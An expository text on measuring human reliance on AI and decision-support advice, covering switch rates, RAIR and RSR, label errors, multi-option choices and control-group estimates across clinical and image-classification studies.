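Medical researchers were counting switches from right to wrong well before the current interest in AI. They use the term *negative consultation* for a case in which a clinician had the right answer before using a system and the wrong one afterwards, and *positive consultation* for the reverse. Goddard (2012) reviewed this research in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated advice.

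Goddard considered negative consultations the clearest measure of the problem, because they leave out people who had the same wrong answer beforehand. The older evidence was weak because researchers usually reported negative consultations in passing, in studies with no comparison group to show how many answers would have changed anyway.

Four studies in the review gave a rate of negative consultations, which ranged from 6% to 11% of all cases. Friedman (1999) found negative consultations in 6% of cases and positive ones in 12%. Berner (2003) found 21 negative consultations in 272 cases, or 8%. McKibbon (2006) reported 11%, but the clinicians in that study chose their own information resources, so a wrong final answer did not necessarily mean they had followed a wrong recommendation.

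In the fourth study, by Westbrook (2005), clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases, while overall accuracy rose from 29% to 50%. They must therefore have switched from wrong to right in about 28% of cases. Because they had been right in only 29% of cases to begin with, they lost about a quarter of their right answers. A right-to-wrong rate calculated over all cases will always look small when people start with few right answers.

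Goddard then ran an experiment to measure negative consultations directly. Twenty-six British general practitioners each read 20 invented patient scenarios and typed what they would prescribe. A simulated decision-support system then displayed a recommendation, and the doctor could revise the prescription. The advice was right for 70% of the scenarios.

| Before advice | After advice | Cases | Share of 520 |
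|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 235 | 45.2% |
| Right | Wrong | 27 | 5.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 68 | 13.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 190 | 36.5% |

The doctors' accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by five to two, for a net gain of 41 correct prescriptions. However, the doctors would have reached 70% by copying every recommendation. The net gain counts all prescriptions equally, although one dangerous new prescription could outweigh several small improvements in dosage.

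The headline rate of 5.2% becomes 17% if the denominator is the 156 wrong recommendations, as Goddard also reports, and 10% if it is the 262 prescriptions that were right before the advice. RAIR and RSR can only be estimated roughly, because the table does not split the cases by whether the advice was right. The estimate assumes that the doctors' first answers were equally accurate whether the advice was right or wrong, and that every change between right and wrong followed the advice. Under these assumptions, wrong advice contradicted a right answer about 79 times and the doctors gave up their answer 27 times, for an RSR of about 66%. Right advice contradicted a wrong answer about 181 times and the doctors accepted the correction 68 times, for an RAIR of about 38%. The sum is 104%, barely above the 100% that random switching would produce.

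Goddard reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Of the 95 changes that altered whether a prescription was right, 28% went from right to wrong. Because 30% of the advice was wrong, Goddard expected 30% from doctors who could not tell good advice from bad, and found no significant difference between the two figures. That benchmark works here only because the doctors began with about half of their answers right. If they had begun with 80% right, wrong advice would have contradicted a right answer in 24% of cases, and right advice would have contradicted a wrong answer in 14%. If the doctors then switched at random, 63% of the changes that altered correctness would go from right to wrong.

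Doctors who switched more often also made more switches to wrong, with a correlation of 0.69. Some of this correlation is unavoidable because every switch to wrong also counts as a switch. Less experienced doctors changed more prescriptions, but Goddard could not establish that they made more harmful changes (p = 0.07). There were only 27 harmful changes in total, so the experiment could detect only large differences. The doctors may not have been typical, since most were recruited through a mailing to about 3,000 practitioners.

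Some newer clinical studies report only the change in accuracy. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) found that the accuracy of people reading radiographs rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong. In the running example, the gain would be 15 points (12 of 80) and the loss 35 (7 of 20). A loss of 4.8 points means that when the AI was wrong, at least 4.8% of answers changed from right to wrong. The true share could be higher, because any changes from wrong to right on the same cases would have offset some of the loss.

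### A biased aid and a balanced one

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a 2025 experiment, shows why researchers report RAIR and RSR separately. The 46 participants, most with little medical knowledge, read lists of symptoms and decided whether each patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They then saw an AI's diagnosis and could revise their own.

Each participant worked through 60 patients with each of two AIs. The researchers had trained one AI on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and the other mostly on dengue cases, so the second diagnosed dengue far too often. In tests the balanced model was right on 82% of cases and the unbalanced one on 73%, but the researchers chose the patients so that each model was right on exactly 30 of the 60. The two therefore looked equally accurate to participants but made different kinds of mistakes.

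| | Balanced AI | Unbalanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 55% | 12% |
| RSR | 58% | 75% |
| Sum | 113% | 87% |

With the unbalanced AI, participants were better at keeping their right answers but accepted hardly any corrections. Both differences were statistically significant, and the difference in RAIR was much larger. The researchers suggest that people noticed the AI kept diagnosing dengue and began to ignore it, even when it was right. If the study had measured only over-reliance, this would have looked like an improvement.

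The sums support the researchers' view that participants could to some extent tell right advice from wrong with the balanced AI. With the unbalanced one they did worse than random switching would predict: they gave up 25% of the right answers that the AI contradicted and corrected only 12% of the wrong ones. (Some of those who gave up a right answer may have moved to the third disease instead of following the AI.)

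The AIs also affected participants' first answers. As participants worked through the unbalanced AI's cases, they became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice. Someone who has learned to say "dengue" will agree with that AI more often, and RAIR and RSR both exclude trials where the first answer matches the advice. The measures therefore omit one way the AI influenced people, and any comparison between the AIs rests on disagreements that the AIs helped to shape.

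### When the ground truth is wrong

The researchers scored diagnoses as right or wrong only against simulated patients, generating 100,000 cases of each disease from symptom lists on medical websites. But they told participants that dengue was "very rare" and that Europe had seen six locally acquired cases. A participant who believed this had good reason to reject a diagnosis of dengue based on vague symptoms. Rejecting dengue when an AI constantly suggests it would produce a high RSR and a low RAIR, which is what the researchers found. Some of the apparent under-reliance may therefore have been a sensible use of the information participants had.

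Unlike agreement and switch rates, every correctness-based count depends on the ground-truth labels. When the user and the aid disagree on a two-option trial, a wrong label swaps which of them is counted as correct. A switch from right to wrong is then counted as an accepted correction, and a justified refusal to switch is counted as an unjustified one.

A perfect user facing the 38 disagreements in the running example would accept all 24 corrections and resist all 14 wrong recommendations. Now suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, at random.

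| | True labels | 10% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 86% | 86% |
| Switch rate | 63% | 63% |
| RAIR | 100% | 94% |
| RSR | 100% | 84% |

On average, 2.4 of the 24 accepted corrections now look like switches to wrong, and 1.4 of the 14 justified refusals look like rejected corrections. RSR is distorted more because it has the smaller denominator and receives more of the misplaced trials. A study with imperfect labels will therefore find overreliance even among people who never over-rely. This distortion grows as the aid becomes more accurate relative to its users.

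Random label errors tend to hide people's ability to judge advice, but labels that share the aid's mistakes can make the aid look better than it is. This may happen when the same flawed records are used both to train an aid and to test it. In the running example, suppose the label repeats the aid's error on four of the 14 trials where only the ordinary user was right, and the user switched on two of those four. The record now shows 5 switches to wrong instead of 7, and 14 accepted corrections instead of 12. The aid's apparent benefit grows from 5 right answers to 9, even though all the user's answers are the same.

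Proxies for the ground truth cause similar problems. A hospital might treat a senior doctor's opinion as the correct answer, but that doctor can be wrong and may have seen the same software's advice.

Whether an answer is right is sometimes a matter of judgment. Goddard had to classify typed prescriptions as right or wrong, although real prescriptions range from ideal to dangerous. Three outside experts coded a sample of 20 answers, and the raters agreed 85% of the time. For some prescriptions with no dose, Goddard coded the first answer according to what the doctor did next. If the doctor later added the correct dose, Goddard marked the original as wrong, to register the improvement. If the doctor followed advice to use an incorrect dose, Goddard marked the original as right, to register the harm. This was a reasonable way to capture the direction of a change, but identical first answers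 could receive opposite codes. The data contained only 27 harmful changes, so different decisions about nine of them would have moved the rate of negative consultations by a third. These decisions don't affect the total number of changes, which was 117 out of 520 prescriptions.

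## Choices with more than two options

With two options, a user who disagrees with the aid can only keep the first answer or adopt the advice. A doctor choosing among four diagnoses can also switch to one that neither the doctor nor the aid had suggested, or replace one wrong diagnosis with another. The doctor and the aid can both be wrong and still disagree, which changes how often they agree by chance.

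### Coincidental agreement with k options

Let q be the chance that the user and the aid give the same answer when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, coincidental agreement becomes

C = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)q

With two options, q is 1, which gives the earlier formula. With k options, q is 1/(k − 1) if either party spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. It is higher if both tend to pick the same wrong option. Suppose there are four options and A is correct. If the user and the aid each pick B on 80% of their errors, C on 10% and D on 10%, then q is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, about twice the value of 1/3 for evenly spread errors.

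In the running example, the user and the aid are both wrong on 6 of the 100 trials. If there are four options and errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, they give the same wrong answer on 2 of these trials and different wrong answers on 4. They therefore initially disagree on 42 trials, up from 38 with two options, and a user who ignored the aid would have an agreement rate of 58% instead of 62%.

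Experiments with simulated aids can make coincidental agreement look rarer than it would be in practice. In *Adjust for Trust*, doctors chose between four diagnoses with help from a simulated AI. When the AI was wrong, it picked at random from the three wrong diagnoses, so the chance that it matched a doctor's own wrong diagnosis (q) was one third, even if the doctors' mistakes clustered on one tempting diagnosis. A real model's errors might cluster on that diagnosis too.

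*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) provides real data with three options. Thirteen ear specialists and trainees each diagnosed 100 photographs of eardrums as showing chronic otitis media (visible as a hole in the eardrum), fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same photographs with an AI's answer on the screen. The clinicians' first diagnoses were right 64% of the time, and the AI's were right 95% of the time. With q at one half, the formula predicts that 803 of the clinicians' 1,300 first diagnoses would match the AI's, and 801 did. This suggests that the errors were close to independent, but it doesn't test q. A clinician and the AI would both be wrong about the same photograph so rarely that any value of q from 0 to 1 would give between 791 and 815 matches.

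Extra options also make agreement with wrong advice a better sign of reliance. In the running example, a user who ignored the aid would match 6 of its 20 wrong recommendations with two options, but only 2 of them with four options. In a task with sixteen categories and errors spread evenly across the wrong ones, a user who was right 60% of the time would match fewer than 3% of wrong recommendations by coincidence.

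### Third answers and switches between mistakes

The table below shows one way the user might handle the four-option version of the running example. A *third answer* is one that differs from both the user's first answer and the advice.

| Starting point | Trials | Kept first answer | Adopted advice | Gave a third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | already the same | 0 |
| User right, aid wrong | 14 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
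| User wrong, aid right | 24 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 2 | 2 | already the same | 0 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 (right) |

The switch rate is 21 of 42. RAIR, the share of needed corrections that the user accepts, is 12 of 24. RSR, the share of right answers that the user keeps against wrong advice, is 7 of 14. All three are 50%, as they were in the two-option version, although the user now behaves differently on the seven trials below.

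| Move | Trials | Switch rate | RAIR | RSR | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer to a third answer | 1 | Not a switch | Left out | Lowers it | No |
| Wrong answer to a third answer, advice right | 2 | Not a switch | Lowers it | Left out | No |
| Wrong answer to the aid's different wrong answer | 3 | Switch | Left out | Left out | Depends on the definition |
| Wrong answer to a third answer, advice wrong | 1 | Not a switch | Left out | Left out | No |

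With two options, subtracting RSR from 100% gives the share of contradicted right answers that the user switched to the aid's wrong answer. Here the subtraction gives 50%, but the user adopted the aid's wrong answer on only 6 of the 14 trials, or 43%. On one other trial, the user switched from the right answer to a wrong option that the aid had not recommended.

Definitions written with two options in mind can become ambiguous when there are more. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, in which participants chose between three diseases, describes correct reliance on the AI as a case where the user was wrong, the AI was right and the user "changes their decision". Taken literally, this would include the two trials above in which the user switched from one wrong answer to another despite correct advice, and RAIR would be 58%.

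Third answers also lower the sum of RAIR and RSR expected by chance. With two options, this sum is about 100% for a user who cannot tell good advice from bad. If such a user gives a third answer on a share t of disagreements, the sum falls to 100% − t. The sum for the unbalanced AI in that experiment was 87%, which looked worse than random switching. Moving to the third disease on 13% of disagreements would be enough to explain the shortfall.

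The researchers set chance at 33% on each measure, which is what someone would score by picking a final answer at random from the three diseases. With the balanced AI, 20 of the 46 participants scored above 33% on both measures. This is a low threshold, because someone who tossed a coin to choose between their own answer and the AI's would score about 50% on both.

Studies differ on whether a switch from one wrong answer to another counts as overreliance. *Adjust for Trust* divides all switches to wrong advice by all disagreements in which the AI was wrong, which gives 9 of 18 in the running example. By this measure, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. The doctors were right 74% of the time on their own, and the simulated AI made its errors at random, so the doctor would already have been wrong in about one in five of these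 disagreements. Accepting the AI's mistake in such a case does not lower accuracy, but the doctor has still followed bad advice. The paper's measure of under-reliance similarly covers every failure to adopt right advice, so a doctor who switches from one wrong diagnosis to another counts the same as a doctor who keeps the original one.

### What a transition table should contain

Researchers who publish a table like the first one above, with five starting points and three responses, let readers calculate every rate discussed so far. A table that records only whether answers were right before and after the advice is less useful. For the same user it would look like this:

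| | Right after advice | Wrong after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right before advice | 63 | 7 |
| Wrong before advice | 13 | 17 |

Of the 17 trials in the last cell, the user kept a wrong answer on 12, switched to a different wrong answer suggested by the aid on 3, and switched to a new wrong answer of their own on 2.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* includes a table of this kind for 1,680 diagnoses that physicians made before and after help from a language model. They were right both times in 808 cases, went from wrong to right in 435, stayed wrong in 437, and never went from right to wrong. This is good evidence that the model did not lead physicians to abandon correct diagnoses, but the table doesn't show how often they replaced a wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the model, which could be more or less dangerous for the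 patient.

Some formulas can also miss changes from one wrong answer to another. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* calculates how often assistance changes a decision by adding the accuracy before and after advice and subtracting twice the share of trials on which both answers are right. This works for the two-option choices that the paper covers. In the four-option example, it gives 70% + 76% − 2 × 63% = 20%, although the user changed 25 answers, because it leaves out the five changes between wrong answers.

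### Influence without adoption

Advice can lead a person to an answer that is neither their first choice nor the one the aid recommended. For instance, a clinician who first sees a healthy eardrum might look again because the AI reports fluid, and notice a small hole instead. The clinician changed the diagnosis because of the AI, but this is counted as a refusal in the switch rate. Counting all changes would include this case, but also changes that had nothing to do with the AI.

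Yi and colleagues counted switches to a third answer separately. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases. The second diagnosis matched the AI's in 395 of these (79%), repeated the first in 90, and was the remaining option in 14.

Those 14 cases, or 3% of disagreements, are weak evidence of influence. In 33 other cases, about 4% of the 801 initial matches, clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. Yi and colleagues attribute this to ordinary inconsistency over the three months between readings. The same inconsistency could account for all 14 third answers and some of the 395 apparent switches.

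The published counts also show that clinicians sometimes switched from one wrong diagnosis to another. They adopted the AI's diagnosis 16 times when it was wrong, but only 13 right diagnoses became wrong after an initial disagreement, so the clinician must already have been wrong in at least three of the 16 cases. The number of harmful or misguided switches is 16 if switches between wrong diagnoses count, and at most 13 if they don't.

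### Sixteen categories of noisy image

In two experiments, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked people to sort distorted photographs into sixteen everyday categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. The advice came from one of three versions of an image-recognition network. Classifier A was less accurate than people, B was about as accurate, and C was more accurate. Participants learned the right answer after each image.

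The first experiment, described in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), used the concurrent protocol. Each of its 132 participants classified 192 images with advice on the screen and 64 without. Because participants did not answer before seeing the advice, the researchers judged reliance from accuracy. Participants were more accurate with help from any of the three classifiers, even the one that was less accurate than they were on their own.

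The researchers defined automation bias as always choosing the AI's answer, and concluded that participants did not show it. Someone who always chose the AI's answer would be exactly as accurate as the AI. Participants were more accurate than classifier A, so they cannot have always copied it. With classifiers B and C, their accuracy was close to the AI's, which is weaker evidence against automation bias because people who copied most of the answers would have had similar accuracy.

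Participants also came close to what the researchers call a theoretical upper bound, the accuracy they would reach if they were right whenever either they or the AI would have been right alone. This is the highest accuracy possible for someone who only chooses between the two answers, but a user can exceed it by giving correct third answers, as on the one trial in the running example where the user found the right answer after both had been wrong. The display may have encouraged third answers because it shaded all sixteen categories by the AI's confidence, which highlighted several categories when the AI was unsure.

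The second experiment tested the effect of this display. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 participants each classify 192 images under the sequential protocol. About half saw the shaded display, and the rest saw only the AI's top choice.

| Effect of the shaded display | Odds of switching | Odds of a right final answer |
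|---|---|---|
| Classifier A (worse than people) | +56% | −23% |
| Classifier B (about equal) | +41% | No significant effect |
| Classifier C (better than people) | −30% | +14% |

The researchers interpret these results as showing that the display made people rely more on the worst AI and less on the best one. They suggest that classifier A's confidence misled people because it was a poor guide to its accuracy. However, they describe switching as any change to the initial classification, which need not be a change to the AI's top choice. If they counted every change, the shaded display could have raised the count by leading people to switch to the AI's second or third choice. The AI would still have influenced those people, but they would not have accepted its top recommendation. Tejeda and colleagues, who used the same task, counted only switches to the AI's prediction after an initial disagreement.

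### Ranked lists and free-text answers

Language models often suggest several answers, and users may reply in their own words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to type a diagnosis for each of 20 cases. One group worked alone. The others received a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

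The radiologists gave only one answer per case, so the study reports no switch rate. It reports an agreement rate, called "adherence", which is the share of diagnoses that matched the model's diagnosis or, for the ranked list, the top entry. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, adherence was 25% to 31% with a single diagnosis and 30% with reasoning, but 63% to 80% with the list, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options discourages doctors from thinking of others.

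The gap is large, but the three formats were wrong on different numbers of cases (five for the single diagnosis, seven for the list's top entry and four for the reasoning), and some of the list's mistakes may have been more tempting. Answers from the group without advice could help to settle this by showing how often radiologists make the same mistakes on their own.

A radiologist who picks the third entry on the model's list has taken one of its suggestions, but is counted as overriding the advice if only the top entry counts as a match. Counting a match with any entry fixes this but includes more coincidental matches. The right diagnosis was at the top of the list in 65% of cases and somewhere on it in 80%. A radiologist who ignored the list and was right 60% of the time, independently of the model, would give a right answer that matched the top entry in 39% of cases and any entry in 48%.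 Shared mistakes would add to both figures.

With free text, someone also has to decide which answers are the same. Suppose a doctor first writes "pneumonia", the model suggests "bacterial pneumonia", and the doctor adopts the longer phrase. This is a switch if the two count as different diagnoses, but otherwise it is an initial agreement and drops out of the switch rate. If five of the 21 switches in the four-option example were refinements like this, treating them as initial agreements would lower the switch rate from 50% to 43% (16 of 37) and leave the agreement rate at 79%. If the user had instead kept the shorter phrase on five other trials, treating those as initial agreements would raise the switch rate to 57% (21 of 37) and the agreement rate to 84%.

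Judges can score open answers consistently, but their agreement depends on the question. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, three judges assessed diagnoses from physicians and an AI, with a kappa of about 0.90 for each. In *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*, two scorers graded a model's lists of possible diagnoses on a quality scale and gave the same score in 72 of 100 cases, for a kappa of 0.57. Two of those cases each had two correct diagnoses, and the researchers marked the model wrong because it named only one.

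Both studies compared answers with the truth, whereas a switch rate requires comparing the user's answers with the aid's. If each case has a single right diagnosis, two answers judged right must match, and an answer judged right must differ from one judged wrong. Two wrong answers may or may not match, so judges need to compare those directly, ideally without knowing which answer the user gave before the advice.

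## Inferring reliance when no first answer was recorded

Switch rates, RAIR and RSR all require the user's first answer. Some more theoretical measures do too. For example, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that researchers have each person's own prediction from before they saw the advice. Most workplaces don't record a first answer, because staff see the recommendation immediately and enter a single decision.

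Schoeffer and colleagues define reliance as adhering to or overriding recommendations, which researchers can count without a first answer. But under that definition, the user in the running example would count as relying on the aid 62% of the time without ever looking at it. To find out whether advice changed any decisions, researchers have to estimate what people would have answered without it.

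### Whether answering first changes the final answer

The obvious solution is to collect a first answer, but doing so may change behaviour. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, and people asked to answer alone may think harder than usual. Steyvers and Kumar cite some studies in which the sequential protocol improved accuracy, presumably through independent reflection, and others that found no difference.

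*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two protocols in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output along with the X-rays. The other eight marked their findings first, then saw the output and could revise their answers.

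| | Advice with the X-ray | First answer, then advice |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings marked as present | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |

Overall agreement is high partly because most findings are absent from most X-rays. The AI flagged only 11% of findings, and the form started with every finding set to "no". On the flagged findings, which are more informative, the concurrent group followed the AI six percentage points more often. The evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.07 on a one-sided test), as expected with 19 participants.

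The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Of those revisions, 65 moved toward the AI, a switch rate of about 5%. In 47 cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged. Subtracting these from the flagged findings in their final answers shows that they had marked about 61% of flagged findings before seeing the flags, and accepted about 10% of the flags they had initially disagreed with.

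Their first answers can also serve as a rough baseline for the other group. If the concurrent group would also have marked 61% of flagged findings without advice, the AI raised that figure by 10 points out of a possible 39, changing about 26% of the answers it could have changed. On this estimate, showing the advice from the start made it more than twice as influential. The estimate is imprecise because the standard errors on the 71% and 65% are about three points each.

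Extra thought does not seem to explain the gap. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although times varied so much between radiologists that the study could have missed a moderate difference. Commitment to the first answer is a more likely explanation. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier findings that people struggle to reverse decisions because they have already put in effort and dislike contradicting themselves, and that those who do reverse a decision tend to feel more regret, even when the outcome improves. Going back over 33 completed answers is also tedious. A switch rate from a sequential experiment may therefore understate how much the same people would rely on the same aid at work.

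The AI's greater influence on the concurrent group did little to improve accuracy, because the group also followed more of the AI's mistakes. On the findings for which the researchers most trusted the ground truth, the concurrent group was right slightly more often when the AI was right (96% against 94%) but less often when the AI was wrong (62% against 66%).

Comparing findings just above and just below the 60% threshold is another way to detect influence without first answers. An AI confidence of 59% is nearly the same assessment as one of 61%, but only the second produces a flag. If radiologists mark findings much more often just above the threshold than just below it, the flag is probably the reason. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that the marking rate jumped 24 points at the threshold in the concurrent group and 11 in the sequential group. Some of the 11 points may not be due to the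 flags, since revisions added only about four points to the sequential group's rate across all flagged findings. The comparison also can't detect any influence of the confidence figure, which the radiologists saw on both sides of the threshold.

### Comparing advised people with a control group

The most direct substitute for a first answer is a control group that judges the same cases without advice. Suppose 25% of the control group choose a particular wrong answer, and 40% of a comparable group choose it when the aid recommends it. The excess is 15 percentage points. Only the 75% who would otherwise have chosen something else could be moved to that answer, so the advice moved 15 / 75, or 20%, of them:

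share moved = (advised rate − unaided rate) / (1 − unaided rate)

This is the earlier formula for recovering the switch rate from agreement, with the control group supplying the rate of coincidental agreement.

The 20% figure is correct only if the advice pushes nobody away from the answer it recommends. Comparison with the control group shows only the net change. If some people dislike the aid and abandon an answer because the aid recommends it, others must have moved toward the advice to replace them. The table shows the two extremes for 100 people.

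| What the person would choose | Nobody pushed away | As many as possible pushed away |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended answer, with or without advice | 25 | 0 |
| The recommended answer only with advice | 15 | 40 |
| The recommended answer only without advice | 0 | 25 |
| Another answer, with or without advice | 60 | 35 |

In both columns, 25 people choose the recommended answer without advice and 40 choose it with advice, so the data fit both columns equally well. Without the assumption, the advice moved between 15 and 40 people toward the recommended answer, or 20% to 53% of those it could have moved. If u is the unaided rate and v is the advised rate, the share of all people moved toward the advice is at least v − u (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of v and 1 − u.

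The true figure is probably near the lower end in most experiments. In the skin-cancer experiment described earlier, participants abandoned only 6 of the 375 answers that the AI had confirmed. At that rate, the advice would push away fewer than one of the 25 people, and the share moved would rise from 20% to about 21%. But those participants had already committed to an answer when the AI agreed with them. People who see the advice first might find it easier to go against it, particularly if they have learned to distrust the aid.

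Researchers can sometimes detect people moving away from the advice by looking at individual cases. If the 15-point average came from a 35-point rise in agreement on one case and a 5-point fall on another, some people must have moved away from the advice on the second case. The share of people who moved toward the advice would then average at least 17.5% across the two cases.

Even with a perfect control group, researchers can estimate the effect of advice on a group but cannot tell whether it changed a particular decision, because they observe only one of that decision's two potential values. In the standard notation used in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), these are D(1) if the person sees the recommendation and D(0) if not. If the advice pushed nobody away from the recommended answer, 15 of the 40 people who chose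 it would have chosen differently without the advice. Each of the 40 therefore has on average a 37.5% chance of having been influenced, but the records of the 15 look the same as those of the other 25. A hospital could not use this method to decide which of its doctors' mistakes the software caused.

Control groups also have to be fairly large. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 15-point excess runs from about 2 to 28 points.

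### Wrong recommendations that people would have rejected

*Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) reports an experiment that shows how much a control condition adds to a simple count of matches. In the experiment, 175 adults answered two kinds of two-option question: which of two similar animals a photograph showed, such as a leopard or a jaguar, and which of two photographs contained more people. Real image-recognition models supplied the recommendations, and the researchers picked the questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong.

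Every participant answered some questions without a recommendation. The researchers compared these answers with what the model would have recommended. The two matched 50.7% of the time for animals and 50.4% for crowds. When participants could see the recommendation, the figures rose to 84.4% and 77.5%.

The accuracy figures allow the same comparison to be made separately for right and wrong recommendations. The last column uses the formula above, on the assumption that the advice led nobody to reject a recommended answer they would have chosen on their own.

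| Task and recommendation | Matched when hidden | Matched when shown | Excess | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, right | 59.4% | 90.7% | 31.3 points | 77% |
| Animals, wrong | 42.0% | 78.1% | 36.1 points | 62% |
| Crowds, right | 72.3% | 90.4% | 18.1 points | 65% |
| Crowds, wrong | 28.6% | 64.6% | 36.0 points | 50% |

People's answers matched wrong recommendations about animals 78% of the time, but they would have made the same mistake 42% of the time without help, so the advice accounts for slightly less than half of these matches. For crowds, answers matched wrong advice less often, 65% of the time, but the advice accounts for more than half of those matches because few people would have made the mistakes alone.

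The two kinds of wrong advice lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, about 36 points each. But participants were better at judging crowds, so they had more right answers to lose, and wrong advice about crowds overturned a smaller share of them.

On the crowd questions, right advice produced an excess only half as large as wrong advice (18 points against 36). Most people already knew the answer when the advice was right, so there were fewer people whose answers it could change. Despite the smaller excess, the shares in the last column suggest that people preferred the right advice.

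The last column averages over three ways of presenting the advice. On some questions participants saw only the recommendation, on others they could also watch short videos about the model and its prediction, and on the rest they had to watch them. The videos made people follow both right and wrong recommendations more often. For crowds, agreement was eight points higher when people had to watch the videos than when they saw only the recommendation.

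Participants did use some warning signs. Half of the wrong recommendations came with an obvious reason for doubt, such as a blurred photograph or very low model probabilities. For animals, people rejected 28% of these, compared with 15% of the other wrong recommendations. Most people still followed both kinds. Participants received a flat payment with no bonus for right answers, which may have made them more tempted to accept any recommendation.

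Suresh and colleagues assigned the conditions to sets of questions at random, so the unaided answers came from the same pool of people as the advised ones. This comparison is much stronger than one with unaided participants from a different study, who may differ in skill or effort. But people who expect advice on later questions might put more or less effort into the questions without it.

### Estimating acceptance case by case

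*Beyond AI advice* uses control groups to fill in missing first answers in existing data. It compares two ways of combining human and AI judgment in ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and the fake hotel reviews. In the usual arrangement, the AI advises a person, who then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI answer independently, and a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie if they disagree. The alternative was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate on average.

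To explain the difference, the researchers needed to know how often advised people gave up an answer that contradicted the AI's. In six datasets the same people had judged the same cases with and without advice, so the researchers could compare each person's two answers. In the other four, one group had worked alone and another had received advice. For these, the researchers estimated acceptance separately for each case:

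acceptance = (agreement in the advised group − agreement in the control group) / disagreement in the control group

They then averaged the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong. Across all ten datasets, they estimated that people adopted the AI's advice in 34% of disagreements when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Independent tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% and 53% of disagreements, respectively. This suggests that people who receive contrary advice give it less weight than the evidence in the case warrants.

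Two rules in the case-by-case calculation affect the estimates. The first, described earlier, sets acceptance to zero when everyone in the control group gives the AI's answer, which lowers the average. This rule matters most when the control group is small. If each person has an 80% chance of matching the AI, a group of five will all match it on about a third of cases.

The researchers also enter zero when the advised group agrees with the AI less often than the control group does. They interpret such cases as people rejecting the advice. But with few people per case, many negative and positive values will occur by chance, and replacing only the negative ones with zero raises the average.

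We can calculate the size of these effects for an invented experiment in which each group has five people per case and everyone has the same chance of matching the aid.

| Unaided people match the aid | Estimate if nobody accepts advice | Estimate if people accept half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 19% | 49% |
| 80% of the time | 28% | 44% |

The estimates are too high when the advice has no effect, and slightly too low when people accept it half the time. As a result, the method makes groups look more alike than they are. In the second row, it estimates a true difference of 50 percentage points as 16.

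Keeping the negative values would not be enough to fix this. The average in the top-left cell would change from +19% to −19%, because a case where only one person in the control group disagreed has a tiny denominator and can produce a ratio as low as −400%. It is better to divide the total change across all cases by the total disagreement in the control group. Chance rises and falls then cancel out, and unanimous cases add nothing to either total. This method gives more weight to cases with more room for change, as a switch rate does when researchers pool all disagreements.

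The problem is probably serious for only one of the four datasets, the hotel reviews from Lai and Tan, where about five people in each condition judged each review. The other three had at least 90 judgments per case. One of those three has a different problem, though. ChatGPT had labeled news headlines as true, false or unsure, and the researchers coded "unsure" as a wrong answer, although 65% of the true headlines had that label. A reader who grew more doubtful after seeing the "unsure" label could therefore count as having accepted wrong advice.

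### Modelling the hidden first answer

In 2022, Tejeda, Kumar, Smyth and Steyvers developed a model in which a person who sees advice alongside a case first forms their own answer, which the researcher never sees. If that answer matches the advice, they submit it. If it doesn't, they adopt the advice with a certain probability and otherwise keep their own answer. The researchers estimate people's unaided skill from trials without advice, then find the probability of adopting advice that best explains the final answers on trials with advice.

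With h as unaided accuracy and s as the hidden probability of switching, the account implies

chance of a right answer when the aid is right = h + (1 − h)s

chance of a right answer when the aid is wrong = h(1 − s)

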